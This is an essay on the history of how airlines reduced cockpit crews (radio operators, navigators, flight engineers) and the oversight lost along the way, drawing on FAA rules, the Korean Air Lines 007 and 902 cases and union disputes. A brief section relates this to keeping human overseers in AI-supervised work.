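# How aviation removed cockpit crew members, what oversight was lost, and what this suggests for human oversight of AI

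## Who sat in the cockpit and what each person checked

Airliners on long ocean routes in the 1940s carried up to five people in the cockpit: a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airliners today fly with two pilots, plus relief pilots on the longest flights. An aircraft's crew complement is the number and kind of people it must have in its cockpit. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and governments argued about crew complement from the 1940s to the 1980s, and the argument resumed around 2020 with proposals to leave one pilot alone at the controls for part of the flight.

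Much of the record comes from the United States. In the 1940s the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules there, and the Civil Aeronautics Administration applied them and certified aircraft and crews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took over both jobs after Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958.

### The five-person cockpit

In 1946, a twin-engine domestic airliner usually had only a captain and a copilot in the cockpit. The other three jobs existed mainly on international routes and on some four-engine aircraft, and few people held them. US airlines had nearly 7,000 pilots and copilots in 1949 but no more than two or three hundred navigators, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Outlook in Air Transportation* (1953).

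The fullest account of who did what is *Duties, Qualifications, Earnings and Working Conditions* (Wood, Pearlman and colleagues, 1946), a careers guide for war veterans and school leavers. It describes a captain with complete authority over the aircraft and everyone in it. By airline custom, not even the company president could overrule a captain who refused to take off. The captain decided how the two pilots divided the work of flying the aircraft, watching the instruments and using the voice radio. The copilot was an assistant and a "captain in training", who at first handled the controls only in good weather over safe terrain. The guide's description of the copilot's job does not mention checking the captain.

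The flight engineer watched the engines, logged their performance and operated some of the controls under the captain's direction. He also made repairs, in the air if necessary, and signed the sheet that recorded the aircraft's weight and balance. On the Lockheed Constellation, a four-engined airliner that entered service in 1946, the engineer was responsible for 395 of the 629 items that needed the crew's attention, according to the FAA's historian Nick Komons in FAA World (1981).

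The navigator prepared the flight plan for the captain's approval and then had to know at all times whether the flight was following it. He worked out the position from speed, heading and elapsed time, from landmarks, from radio bearings and from the stars. Time magazine described one navigator on a Constellation bound for the Azores who climbed into the astrodome, a plastic bubble on top of the fuselage, to take star sights with a sextant and vanished in a rush of air. The radio operator supplied the bearings, which are directions to known ground stations, and exchanged weather reports and messages in Morse code or by voice. Twice an hour he listened on the international distress frequency.

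Where these people sat affected what they could see. According to a forum contributor in *Looking for flight deck information on the Lockheed Constellation* (2016), the Constellation's engineer sat behind the copilot, facing the side wall, and the radio operator sat behind the captain, facing backwards. *The Making of a Flight Engineer*, a former engineer's memoir, puts the engineer on Douglas airliners in a fold-down seat between the two pilots, which was a much better place to watch them from.

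In 1949 the editor of Flight magazine rode in the cockpit of a new Boeing Stratocruiser that BOAC, the British overseas airline, was collecting from Seattle. *Flying a B.O.A.C. Stratocruiser* (2009) reprints the editor's article, which describes the crew at work. Before the crew started the engines, the first officer (the copilot) read out a list of 45 items and then another of 26, and whoever was responsible for an item answered aloud. The radio officer answered for the radios, the engineer for the quantities of fuel and oil, and the steward for the cabin and the cargo doors. To start an engine, the first officer looked back at the propeller and counted eight blades going past, and the engineer switched on the ignition only after that count. On the take-off run the captain steered and opened the throttles, the first officer held the control wheel and called out the speeds, and the engineer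 completed the throttle setting on the captain's order.

The crew nearly left with a fault. After the first engine start, someone noticed that the hydraulic tank's level had dropped a lot and told the captain, and the crew shut everything down. Mechanics had changed the tank and drained the system that day, then refilled the tank but not the pipes.

Noticing the falling fluid was an example of monitoring, which means watching the aircraft, its automation or a colleague for any departure from what the crew intends. A cross-check is narrower, because it requires a second person to independently check a reading, a setting or an action. The spoken checklist was only partly a cross-check. When the first officer asked about the engineer's pre-flight check and the engineer answered "Completed", the first officer learned that the engineer believed he had done it, but this was not a second inspection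 of the engines.

### What an extra person supplies

An extra person in the cockpit can share tasks, cross-check the others' work, fill in if a colleague falls ill, and observe the other crew members from an outside perspective. People who argued about crew size often didn't distinguish between these benefits, though evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

Extra hands are the easiest benefit of a larger crew to see and count. They reduce each crew member's workload, which is the physical and mental demand of their tasks in the time available. If the flight engineer looks after the engines, the pilots can give more of their attention to flying.

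How well a cross-check works depends on who does it and where their information comes from. A navigator who fixes the aircraft's position from the stars can expose an error in the pilots' compass heading. But two people who read the same faulty instrument will make the same mistake, even if both read it carefully.

A reserve is a person who can take over when a colleague is incapacitated, meaning that the colleague suddenly or gradually loses the ability to do the job. A navigator who cannot fly is therefore not a reserve for the captain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that some airlines around 1950 hired only flight engineers who had a pilot's certificate or could obtain one, so that the engineer could serve as a pilot in an emergency. The best simple evidence for the value of a reserve is in the FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), a guidance document for manufacturers. Between January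 1980 and July 1989, US accident investigators recorded 262 cases of pilot incapacitation in private and other non-commercial flying, with 180 deaths, all of which the FAA attributed to the pilot flying alone. Airline flying had 51 cases over the same period, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally each time. Private flying differs from airline flying in other ways that may explain some of the contrast, but the figures still strongly support having a second pilot. They don't support having a third crew member, because the other pilot was enough in all 51 cases.

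The outside view is the hardest to measure. A crew member who is not handling the controls may see that both pilots are absorbed in the same fault and nobody is watching the altitude, or that the captain has become slow and vague. Airlines can turn some of this into procedure. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes an airline rule under which one pilot takes control if the other fails to respond properly to two spoken calls. Such a rule works only if somebody is watching the colleague as well as the aircraft. Whether a third person does this well is disputed. Pilots' and engineers' unions told the task force that the third crew member caught errors before they grew into accidents. Manufacturers and airlines replied that two people watch each other more closely and that a third with little to do becomes a distraction.

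A machine can take over a crew member's task, such as managing fuel, without replacing everything else that person did. Large airliners carry fuel in several tanks, and for decades a flight engineer operated the valves and pumps that fed the engines and kept the aircraft in balance. Suppose a manufacturer installs an automatic controller that does this perfectly. The engineer is no longer needed to manage fuel, but the controller can't detect that the captain has set the wrong altitude, land the aircraft if a pilot collapses, or monitor how the two pilots are working together. More equipment, such as an altitude alarm, can fill some of these gaps, and the two remaining pilots can fill others for each other, but someone first has to list what the engineer did besides managing fuel.

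American rules in the 1940s assigned each specialist a single task. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Additional Flight Crew Complement for Foreign and Overseas Scheduled Air Carrier Aircraft* (1948) required airlines to carry a radio operator "solely" for communication on routes that needed Morse code, and a navigator "solely" for navigation on routes that needed star sights or other methods the pilots could not manage from their seats. The flight engineer, compulsory on the heaviest aircraft, also had to work only as an engineer. A specialist's place in the cockpit was therefore secure only while the task was still needed.

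The flight engineer lasted longest. According to the aviation website Key.Aero, all widebody (twin-aisle) airliners had three-person cockpits until the early 1980s. The US government's Occupational Outlook Quarterly reported in 2007 that some large jets still had flight engineers.

| Position | When it began to leave | Who or what took over the tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | By August 1946 on at least one route; on more routes from August 1949 | Pilots, using voice radio | Wood and colleagues; Bureau of Labor Statistics |
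| Navigator | By 1949 at one or two overseas airlines | Pilots, with growing help from radio aids | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Flight engineer | 1965 on new short-range jets; early 1980s on widebodies | Pilots and automatic systems | McLucas and colleagues; Key.Aero |

### How regulators set the minimum crew today

An aircraft type's minimum crew is the smallest crew a regulator certifies it to fly with. In the United States, a new design needs a type certificate from the FAA before it can enter service, and the manufacturer applying for the certificate proposes the minimum crew. Section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Minimum flight crew* (2014), requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation" rather than a specific number. Whether a crew is sufficient depends on the workload on each member, how easily the right person can reach and operate the necessary controls, and the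 kind of operation the aircraft will be approved for.

The criteria are in an appendix that dates from 1965, when the FAA replaced a rule based on aircraft weight with one based on workload. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 25, App. D* (2011), lists six basic functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. The same six stood in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 25* in June 2026. Ten workload factors follow:

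- access to the controls, and how simple they are to use
- how easily the crew can see the instruments and failure warnings
- the number, urgency and complexity of procedures, fuel management in particular
- the degree and duration of concentrated mental and physical effort
- the monitoring that fuel, hydraulic, electrical and other systems need en route
- tasks that take a crew member away from his or her station
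- automation that isolates a failure without action by the crew
- the communication and navigation workload
- emergencies that may lead to other emergencies
- the incapacitation of a crew member, where the operating rules require at least two pilots

This inventory of tasks is thorough, and its last item covers the need for a reserve. The only monitoring it lists is of aircraft systems. No item covers one crew member checking another, or anyone watching the crew as a whole.

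The 1993 guidance, which the FAA still lists as active, explains how a manufacturer can show that its proposed crew is sufficient. Early in the design, the manufacturer analyses the work, for instance by calculating what percentage of the available time the tasks take. The most common basis for accepting a new cockpit is a comparison with an older one proven in service. Pilots then fly the aircraft on realistic routes, in bad weather and dense traffic, with equipment failures, and with one crew member acting as if totally incapacitated. The FAA strongly recommends that some of these pilots be "line pilots", who fly similar aircraft for airlines every day. Observers record the crew's errors and missed communications, and the certification team must agree that properly trained pilots can do all the work.

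The party that wants the smaller crew must produce the evidence, and a public body must be satisfied with it. This is a strength of the system, but its timing and standard are weaknesses. According to the guidance, the manufacturer's design usually fixes the crew size from the outset, and the tests serve to corroborate a prediction. If the tests reveal a problem, the FAA expects the manufacturer to redesign a system or change a procedure, and does not mention adding a person. The standard is that the proposed crew be sufficient, so a manufacturer can meet it without testing the same aircraft with one more person aboard. The observers' records of errors might reveal that a cross-check had been lost, but only if the evaluators had comparable records from a cockpit that still had it.

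An aircraft's certificate sets the minimum crew, and airlines sometimes add more people. The Boeing Stratoliner of 1940 was certified for two pilots, but TWA added a flight engineer to relieve them of mechanical work. Union contracts can also require a larger crew. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, yet in 1970 a federal arbitration panel ordered United Air Lines to fly it with three throughout its next contract with the pilots, as McLucas and colleagues recorded. Operating rules can also require more crew than the design standard. The design standard does not expressly forbid a single-pilot airliner, although the FAA has been reluctant to approve one.

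### Human overseers outside aviation

Other industries now face similar decisions. A human overseer is a person an organisation keeps in an automated process to watch, approve, correct or stop it. Examples are the safety driver in a self-driving car, the radiologist who reads a mammogram that software has also read, and the programmer who reviews code before release. An AI-supervised workflow is one in which an AI system does or checks most of the steps and any people who remain are only overseers.

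People who oversee AI do different jobs. The safety driver seldom touches the wheel and is there mainly to monitor and take over. The radiologist and the programmer cross-check the machine's work, and the value of that check depends on whether they make different mistakes from the machine. A company that counts only the tasks these people perform will find them easy to remove, much as the airlines found the radio operator. What evidence would justify removing such a person, and who should have to provide it?

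## The radio operator and the navigator

### Voice radio and the radio operator

On ocean routes in the 1940s, a trained operator could often read Morse code through static that would have drowned out speech. As long-range voice radio improved, pilots could talk to the ground directly. The Civil Aeronautics Board required a radio operator only where Morse was used, so airlines could drop the job route by route during the decade as voice radio became good enough.

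The rule on radio operators depended only on how a route's messages were sent, so no regulator had to decide that airliners were as safe without an operator. The rule did not cover the bearings he took for the navigator or his monitoring of the distress frequency.

### How the navigator's routes disappeared

Whether a flight carried a navigator also depended on the route and on whether the pilots could navigate from their own seats. In 1961 President Kennedy appointed a three-member board, Emergency Board No. 140, to investigate a dispute between TWA and its navigators. Its *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1961) sets out the rule then in force. If a flight would normally go more than an hour without a reliable position from ground aids, the crew had to use star sights or another specialised method. For shorter gaps the government decided case by case, considering weather,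 traffic and fuel.

As radio beacons spread, TWA took navigators off the Paris–Rome route in July 1953, off four Mediterranean routes in 1954, and off the stages between Cairo and Bangkok from 1956 to 1958. The navigators went on strike over their removal from Paris–Rome, and the agreement that ended the strike on 21 July 1953 recognised the company's "inherent rights" to fly any route without them.

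That left navigators on the North Atlantic, where Doppler radar threatened to replace them. Time's *Errors in the Air* describes a system that sent three or four narrow radar beams down from the aircraft. The aircraft's motion changed the frequency of the echoes, and a computer used the change to calculate forward progress and sideways drift. Small errors accumulated, so TWA paired Doppler with Loran, which finds a position from the timing of signals from ground stations. By October 1959, TWA had decided to test whether pilots could use the two systems instead of star sights. The FAA planned to station two radar ships in the Atlantic, which would have provided an independent check by comparing each TWA aircraft's Doppler track with its true course.

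Jets had meanwhile made the navigator's method less reliable. Propeller aircraft mostly crossed the ocean at night, but jets often crossed by day, and a westbound jet kept pace with the sun. The sun alone does not give enough information to fix a position. The resulting errors led the FAA to restrict some of TWA's North Atlantic flights.

The navigators' union, the Transport Workers Union, argued that Doppler merely transferred the navigator's work to the pilots. TWA replied that navigation had always been the pilots' work and that navigators had only filled in where pilots lacked the aids to do it. At other airlines, navigators operated Doppler and used it to check star sights. However, the board's account of the arguments covers who owned the task and what its loss was worth, but not how often a navigator caught an error that the pilots had missed.

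The board refused to recommend a clause that would have guaranteed navigators their place, because nobody could yet tell how much of the job would remain. It recommended better severance pay instead. It also pointed out that the FAA would at most permit flights without navigators, so removing them would be the airlines' choice.

TWA's severance figures imply that its 57 navigators earned about $875,000 a year in total. The severance TWA offered would have cost about $1 million, so the saved wages would have covered it in roughly fourteen months, not counting the price of the new equipment.

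According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation, the FAA approved Doppler in 1961 on condition that airlines trained their pilots and changed their procedures. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) still made its crews use Loran or a similar aid alongside it. The *History of Trans-Oceanic Navigation and Communication at Seaboard* records that TWA had Doppler in its Boeing 707s from 1962. A former Pan Am pilot told the aviation blog Jetwhine (2024) that the airline was dismissing its navigators in 1968 while it installed inertial navigation. The pilot said that in 1969 the FAA suddenly required a navigator again on some Pacific flights, and on any flight with one of its two Doppler units out of order. Pan Am sent its 200 most junior pilots to navigation school.

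### How inertial navigation works

An inertial navigation system is self-contained and receives no navigation signals from outside, as the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) explains. It works out where the aircraft is from where it started and how it has moved since:

1. While the aircraft is parked, a crew member types in its latitude and longitude. The unit finds the vertical by sensing gravity and finds north by sensing the Earth's rotation.
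2. In flight, gyroscopes keep track of the unit's orientation and accelerometers measure its acceleration.
3. The computer allows for gravity and adds up the acceleration over time to get velocity.
4. It adds up the velocity to get the distance and direction travelled, and adds that to the starting position.
5. It compares the result with the waypoints, the points along the route whose coordinates the crew has also typed in, and can steer the autopilot from one to the next.

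Position at time *t* is p(t) = p(0) + ∫v dt, where v = ∫a dt. The starting position p(0) is a number someone entered.

Large airliners carried three navigation units so that a fault in one would show up. If the crew types the same wrong position into all three, each unit's calculated position is off by that shared error plus the unit's own small drift. Comparing two units cancels the shared error and leaves only the difference between their drifts. On Korean Air Lines' Boeing 747s, a warning appeared if one unit differed from the other two by more than 35 nautical miles (65 kilometres), so three units with the same wrong starting position would agree closely and trigger no warning. A unit can detect a badly wrong latitude from the Earth's rotation, but it has no such check on longitude.

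Korean Air Lines had the copilot enter the starting position in all three units and required every member of the flight crew to check the entry. This guards against a typing error if they really look. A star sight or a radio bearing is a different kind of check because it does not depend on the typed number. The navigator had routinely supplied such fixes. Other sources, including Loran and ground radar, could supply them too, but a fix could reveal an error only if somebody compared it with the inertial position.

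### Korean Air Lines 007

Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 carrying 269 people, left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 with a flight crew of three and no navigator. More than five hours later, a Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing everyone aboard. The plane was 360 miles off course, according to Sayle's *Closing the File on Flight 007* (1993). Russia handed over the flight recorders in January 1993. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, then completed its inquiry in *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation Regarding the Shooting Down* (1993).

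The radio beacon at Anchorage was out of service that night, so the crew could not use the normal method to make sure they were on the airway west. They switched on the autopilot about two minutes after lift-off. A controller had cleared them to fly direct to Bethel, a beacon in western Alaska, and they put the autopilot in heading mode, which holds a fixed compass heading. To follow the programmed route, they had to turn a switch to "INS", and the autopilot would lock on to the route only if the aircraft was within 7.5 nautical miles of it. ICAO concluded that the crew either never turned the switch or turned it when the aircraft was already too far from the route. The aircraft held the same heading until the attack.

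The information that would have exposed the error was on the displays, but the crew didn't act on it. A wrong starting position was not the cause, and ICAO judged it virtually impossible that any malfunction of the inertial units had kept the aircraft on one heading for five hours.

No light showed that the autopilot was in heading mode, and ICAO found from similar incidents that crews quite often forgot to switch back to inertial navigation. The displayed time to the next waypoint was misleading because the computer calculated it along the planned track, so it counted down normally even when the aircraft was off track. The distance to the waypoint was a better clue because it was measured from the aircraft's actual position. ICAO explained that this distance could never fall below the distance the aircraft was off track.

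The crew had another clue about twenty minutes before the attack, when they compared winds with a second Korean Air Lines flight, which both crews believed was four minutes behind on the same route. Flight 007 reported 15 knots from the south-west, and the other flight reported 35 knots from the north-east. After a pause, 007's crew answered "maybe it can be so". ICAO took their acceptance of the mismatch as a sign of reduced awareness. ICAO also found that the crew's schedule could have tired them.

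The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces a dissenting account that defends the Soviet air defence forces and suggests that the crew may have followed the route deliberately rather than by mistake. The account concedes that the evidence does not establish this, and ICAO found nothing to suggest that the crew knew they were off course.

A navigator who plotted the aircraft's position every hour would have had several chances to find the error. Plotting the coordinates from the inertial display on a chart would have been enough, without star sightings, and a pilot could have done that too. The flight engineer, the third person in the cockpit, did not catch the error either. An extra crew member provides a cross-check on position only if checking it is part of their job.

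### Korean Air Lines 902

Five years earlier, on the night of 20 April 1978, Korean Air Lines flight 902 had also strayed into Soviet airspace while flying from Paris to Seoul by way of Anchorage. A fighter hit the Boeing 707 with a missile, killing two passengers, and the crew landed on a frozen lake, according to HistoryNet. Popular accounts list a navigator among the crew, which is plausible for a 707 on a polar route, but an official crew list is needed to confirm it.

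If a navigator was aboard, he did not prevent a very large error, and it is unclear why. According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Korean Airlines Flight 902*, nobody ever gave a satisfactory explanation for the change of course. The navigator may have taken a bad fix, or a good one that the pilots ignored, or none at all. Neither flight can show how often navigators caught errors, because that would take counts from many flights.

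### Counting large errors over the North Atlantic

Authorities on the North Atlantic did collect such counts, but to decide how close together aircraft could safely fly. Aircraft crossed the ocean on parallel tracks 120 nautical miles apart, beyond the range of radar on land. Airlines wanted the tracks closer together so that more flights could use the quickest route, and in 1965 ICAO set up a planning group to study the question. Radars on the coast and on ships measured how far aircraft were from their assigned tracks, and ICAO (1968) examined 13 cases in which aircraft were more than 45 nautical miles off track in mid-ocean. The group rejected a spacing of 90 nautical miles.

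It had also fixed a target, later set at 0.2 accidents per ten million flying hours. FAA's *Considerations on Collision Risk Analysis for Decision Making in the NAT Region* (1981) put this at about one collision in 150 years. Nobody could test such a rate by waiting for collisions, so the group used a mathematical model to translate it into a tolerable rate of large navigation errors. ICAO's *Report of the Limited North Atlantic Regional Air Navigation Meeting* (1976) set three limits, designed for tracks 60 nautical miles apart:

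- The standard deviation of sideways errors had to be under 6.3 nautical miles.
- Aircraft could spend less than 1 hour in about 1,900 at 30 nautical miles or more off track, where they would be closer to the next track than to their own.
- They could spend less than 1 hour in about 8,000 between 50 and 70 nautical miles off track, which amounts to flying along the next track.

The limits took effect on 29 December 1977, as the Atlantic's Loran-A stations began to close. Controllers reported every observed error of 25 nautical miles or more, and airlines and governments had to follow up each one. The FAA's *General Aviation Procedures for Flight in North Atlantic Minimum Navigation Performance Specifications* (1977) warned that too many large errors might lead ICAO to increase the spacing.

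The statistical test for the third limit was designed to distinguish a rate at the limit from a rate twice as high, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. A test with a fixed number of flights would have needed 120,900. The designers preferred to update the result after each flight, which they expected to take fewer than 70,000 flights if aircraft were meeting the limit.

From early 1978 the results failed to show with enough confidence that they were. Monitors found more waypoint errors and more communication errors between crews and controllers than expected. They also saw a cluster of aircraft about 60 nautical miles off track. One degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles, so a crew that typed one wrong digit could put the aircraft on its neighbour's track, which probably explains part of the cluster. The inertial units would have flown such a route accurately, and comparing them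 with one another would not have revealed the mistake.

ICAO's council planned to introduce the closer spacing on 5 October 1978. It postponed the change to April 1979, then indefinitely, and finally approved it for 30 October 1980. By then some members of the planning group wanted to give waypoint errors less weight, arguing that an aircraft making one is a danger only near the mistaken waypoint. This usually lowered the estimated risk. The FAA objected that the actual risk had not changed, and that the limits and the target belonged to the original model. The dispute was still unresolved in March 1981, five months after the closer spacing took effect.

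Even so, this was a better check than the one the FAA applied when it certified airliners to fly without a flight engineer. The certification criteria set no maximum rate of errors in airline service. On the North Atlantic, the authorities set a tolerable error rate in advance, measured the actual rate by radar rather than relying on the airlines' reports, and withheld the benefit for two years when the results fell short.

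But the monitoring did not test the decision to remove navigators. Most of the traffic already used the newer equipment when the limits took effect, and the limits were the same for flights with and without a navigator. The remedy for too many errors was to space aircraft farther apart, and the scheme did not cover the North Pacific, where flight 007 was lost. The monitoring continued after the argument over crews had ended. OPSGROUP's *Safety Net on the NAT* reports that the planning group reviewed 266 events in 2019, and that the leading cause of flying in the wrong place was confusion between the filed flight plan and the route controllers had cleared.

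## The flight engineer rule of 1948 and its repeal in 1965

In 1948, while airlines were dropping radio operators from their ocean routes, the US government ordered them to carry a flight engineer on their largest aircraft, even on domestic flights. The order started a fight between two unions, and as a result some jets at one point flew with four people in the cockpit. In 1965, the FAA replaced the order with a rule based on workload.

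### The pilots' count and the 1947 crashes

After the war, federal rules required only a pilot and a copilot on domestic flights. When airlines brought four-engined aircraft onto those routes, pilots complained that two people could no longer manage the cockpit. They counted the instruments, levers, buttons and switches that needed their attention. FAA World reports 188 in the twin-engined Douglas DC-3, the most widely used airliner before the war, 343 in the four-engined DC-4 and 445 in its successor, the DC-6. The Constellation had the most, 629, but its engineer handled 395 of them, leaving 234 to the pilots. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), asked the airlines to put an engineer on every four-engined aircraft.

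The count was a crude measure. A switch that a pilot touches once before take-off counted as much as an instrument he reads every few seconds. The totals also did not show how many items were too many, since the DC-3's 188 was just the number pilots were used to. The airlines replied that the work on each item had become easier. Carburettors now worked automatically, new devices measured fuel flow, and torque meters showed engine power directly.

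A series of fatal crashes in the first half of 1947 gave the pilots an opportunity. In June, President Truman appointed a Special Board of Inquiry on Air Safety under James Landis. Landis recommended that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) consider requiring another crew member on four-engined airliners, and the CAB held hearings in October.

McLucas and colleagues summarise each side's position. The pilots and engineers argued that heavier traffic, more complex aircraft, constant radio calls and harder navigation were tiring pilots and making accidents more likely. Every manufacturer except Lockheed opposed a third crew member, as did the Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines. Only two airlines, Eastern and TWA, supported one, and both had committed to the Constellation, which already had an engineer's seat. The companies' opinions on safety matched the aircraft they were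 selling or buying. That doesn't make the opinions wrong, but it left the Civil Aeronautics Board with few witnesses who had no stake in the decision.

The airlines also argued that domestic flights no longer needed the work engineers had done in the past, which was to repair aircraft at remote airfields, control engine power and monitor fuel. They had a good case on repairs, because domestic airports had mechanics. But someone still had to control the power and monitor the fuel on domestic flights. Those duties had passed to the pilots, and the hearings were supposed to determine whether the pilots had time for them.

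### Eighty thousand pounds

In April 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board required a flight engineer on every four-engined airliner with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes). It reaffirmed the rule on 5 October, reasoning that the new aircraft had so many items to attend to that the pilots' capacity "may at times be exceeded" (quoted in Emergency Board No. 120, *Report to the President*, 1958). An engineer could take over mechanical duties when the pilots were busiest, for instance while flying on instruments, struggling with a poor radio signal or following complicated instructions from traffic control.

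This argument was about workload, but the rule used aircraft weight as its test. Nick Komons, the FAA's historian, called the rule arbitrary in FAA World because cockpit design determines how hard pilots work, and a heavy aircraft can have a simple cockpit. Regulators had used weight before, when they required a copilot from October 1931 on any scheduled airliner of 15,000 pounds or more, with alternative tests based on seats and flying hours. A weight limit is easy to enforce because anyone can look up the figure. But the Board had a better model in its own 1945 requirement for an engineer on international flights if the design of the aircraft called for one.

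Komons's second criticism was that none of the crashes had happened, directly or indirectly, because an engineer was missing. He doesn't name the crashes or give any findings, so readers can't check the claim from his article. He was also writing in the FAA's staff magazine, two months after a presidential task force had upheld the agency's approval of a new two-pilot airliner. Even if he was right about the causes, an engineer might have noticed something in time on one of those flights, and investigators of the period had little reason to consider that possibility. Still, the Board had the burden of showing that an engineer would have helped, and it apparently never did.

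The third criticism is the most damaging. Most of the accidents involved the DC-4, which weighed 73,000 pounds and so escaped the automatic requirement. Komons suspected that the Board had set the limit to spare the airlines expense. The pilots' own figures make the result look odd:

| Aircraft | Items needing attention | Items left to the two pilots | Engineer automatically required from 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
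| DC-3 | 188 | 188 | No |
| DC-4 | 343 | 343 | No |
| DC-6 | 445 | 445, if the engineer could reach none of them | Yes |
| Constellation | 629 | 234 | Yes |

By this measure, the pilots of a DC-4 had about 50 percent more items to look after than the pilots of a Constellation, and no engineer to help them. By 1961, at least, officials had some power to override the exemption for individual aircraft. That year, Emergency Board No. 136 described a second part of the rule, alongside the fixed limit, that let the head of the FAA require an engineer on any four-engined aircraft above 30,000 pounds.

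### The engineer in the jump seat

The rule affected only three aircraft types. The Constellation already had an engineer, and Boeing could still alter the cockpit of its Stratocruiser, which had not yet entered service. That left the DC-6, which airlines had been flying with two pilots since April 1947.

American Airlines asked the Board for an exemption and wrote, "There is nothing whatever for a flight engineer to do in a DC-6." The cockpit had no engineer's station, so the engineer would have to sit on the jump seat, a spare seat in the centre, where American said he would be in the way and might make the flight less safe. The Board refused because it said an engineer could perform important duties from the jump seat and would give the crew an extra pair of eyes.

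Komons thought this was a practical dodge because it saved Douglas and the airlines the cost of rebuilding the cockpit. It also changed the purpose of the rule. The Board had justified the engineer as someone who would take mechanical work off the pilots, but according to Komons a man in the jump seat could not reach any dial, button or switch. He could still monitor the pilots and their instruments. That may have been useful, but the Board had gathered only weak evidence about workload and none about how many mistakes an observer catches.

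Airlines did find work for these engineers. Emergency Board No. 120 found that by 1958 Eastern's engineers were watching the gauges for early signs of trouble in the engines and other systems and reporting them to the captain and to mechanics on the ground. The job differed on Douglas aircraft, which still had no separate engineer's station. A count of the faults that jump-seat engineers spotted before the pilots did would have properly tested the Civil Aeronautics Board's claim, but neither the 1958 board nor Komons mentions one.

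### Two unions and one seat

The Civil Aeronautics Board did not say whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot. Airlines had already used engineers for both kinds of work. In 1933 Pan American began carrying mechanics in Latin America, where few airfields could service an aircraft. On its later Boeing 314 flying boats, the engineer could reach the engines in flight and repair them. TWA's Stratoliner engineers were also mechanics, but they spent the flight relieving the pilots.

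Eight airlines filled the new seat with mechanics and four with pilots who had earned an engineer's certificate. United used both. Delta chose pilots mainly because its executives expected a mechanic to resent a job with no prospect of promotion, while a pilot could start in the engineer's seat and rise to captain.

ALPA had pressed for the engineers but refused to let them join. Most engineers wanted their own union, and in December 1948 the American Federation of Labor chartered the Flight Engineers' International Association. On three airlines the right to represent engineers changed hands seven times in ten years. In 1955 United decided to take only engineers who were also qualified pilots, and the engineers struck for 51 days. United broke the strike by using ALPA members in their place.

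The dispute continued in flight. Captains ordered engineers out of the cockpit, and a pilot recalled that crews at one airline had drawn chalk lines on the floor to mark who was responsible for what. This friction was itself a safety problem, because an engineer who sees a fuel gauge falling helps only if he tells the captain and the captain listens. Emergency Board No. 120 included a warning about the friction in its otherwise favourable findings on safety.

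Jets threatened pilots' jobs, which made the engineer's seat more important to them. One Boeing 707 or DC-8 could do the work of three DC-7s, the propeller aircraft it was replacing. Three DC-7s needed six pilots at any one time, while one jet needed two, or three if a third pilot took the engineer's seat. A former ALPA president said that flight crews had always feared that "the machine is somehow going to displace the people". Airlines expected traffic to grow, but nobody knew whether it would grow fast enough to keep every pilot employed.

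In 1956 ALPA adopted a mandatory policy that a qualified pilot must occupy every crew position on a turbine-powered aircraft. It also finally opened its membership to engineers. ALPA defended the policy entirely on grounds of safety. It argued that jets would be faster and would need closer teamwork, which was impossible with a non-pilot in the crew, and that a third pilot could replace either of the others in an emergency. The foreword to Hopkins's *Flying the Line*, a history of ALPA, describes it as both a militant union and a professional body that had done a great deal for aviation. ALPA acted in both roles in the dispute over the third seat.

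### The Eastern Air Lines inquiry of 1958

By early 1958, Eastern's pilots and engineers were each threatening not to fly its new jets unless Eastern met their demands. Under the Railway Labor Act, the president could appoint a temporary emergency board to investigate a dispute that might stop essential transport. The board could recommend terms but not impose them. Emergency Board No. 120 heard 27 days of evidence on the engineers' case, which filled 3,877 pages. Its three members also heard the pilots' case.

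The engineers wanted everyone in the third seat to hold a mechanic's licence. They argued that a trained mechanic would recognise early signs of a fault that a pilot would miss. They also wanted Eastern to keep carrying engineers on its heavy aircraft even if the government dropped the rule. The pilots wanted every cockpit seat on the new aircraft to go to a pilot.

Eastern stayed officially neutral but supplied some figures. In 1957 its twin-engined aircraft, which carried two pilots and no engineer, had fewer engine failures per hour flown than its larger aircraft. They also had lower overhaul costs per hour, although they took off more often. This counted against the engineers' claim to prevent mechanical trouble, but the board was right not to rely on this evidence, because the larger aircraft spent longer in the climb, which is hard on engines.

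The board concluded that on piston-engine propeller aircraft, engineers trained as pilots and engineers trained as mechanics had been equally satisfactory. It relied on the good safety records of airlines that used each kind, but serious accidents were too rare for those records to reveal anything but a large difference. The board also found that no duty in Eastern's job description for engineers required a mechanic's licence, and it judged that the engineers' demands were designed mainly to keep pilots out of the engineer's seat.

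For jets, the board largely sided with the pilots. A jet had no propellers, cowl flaps or cylinder temperatures to manage. Backup systems would cover many failures, and hardly anything could be repaired in the air. The pilots would face higher speeds, heavy fuel consumption at low altitude and the danger of a sudden loss of cabin pressure. The board wanted a third person who could navigate, use the radio, give a pilot a rest and land the aircraft if necessary.

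The board looked for support from the US Air Force, which did not have an airline's commercial worries. The Air Force flew its B-47 and B-52 jet bombers and its KC-135 tanker, the military relative of the Boeing 707, without flight engineers. This was some evidence that a large jet did not need a mechanic on board, although bomber and tanker crews do different work from airline crews. It might also have led the board to ask whether an airliner needed a third crew member at all. But the rule required one, and both unions wanted one, so the parties argued only about his training.

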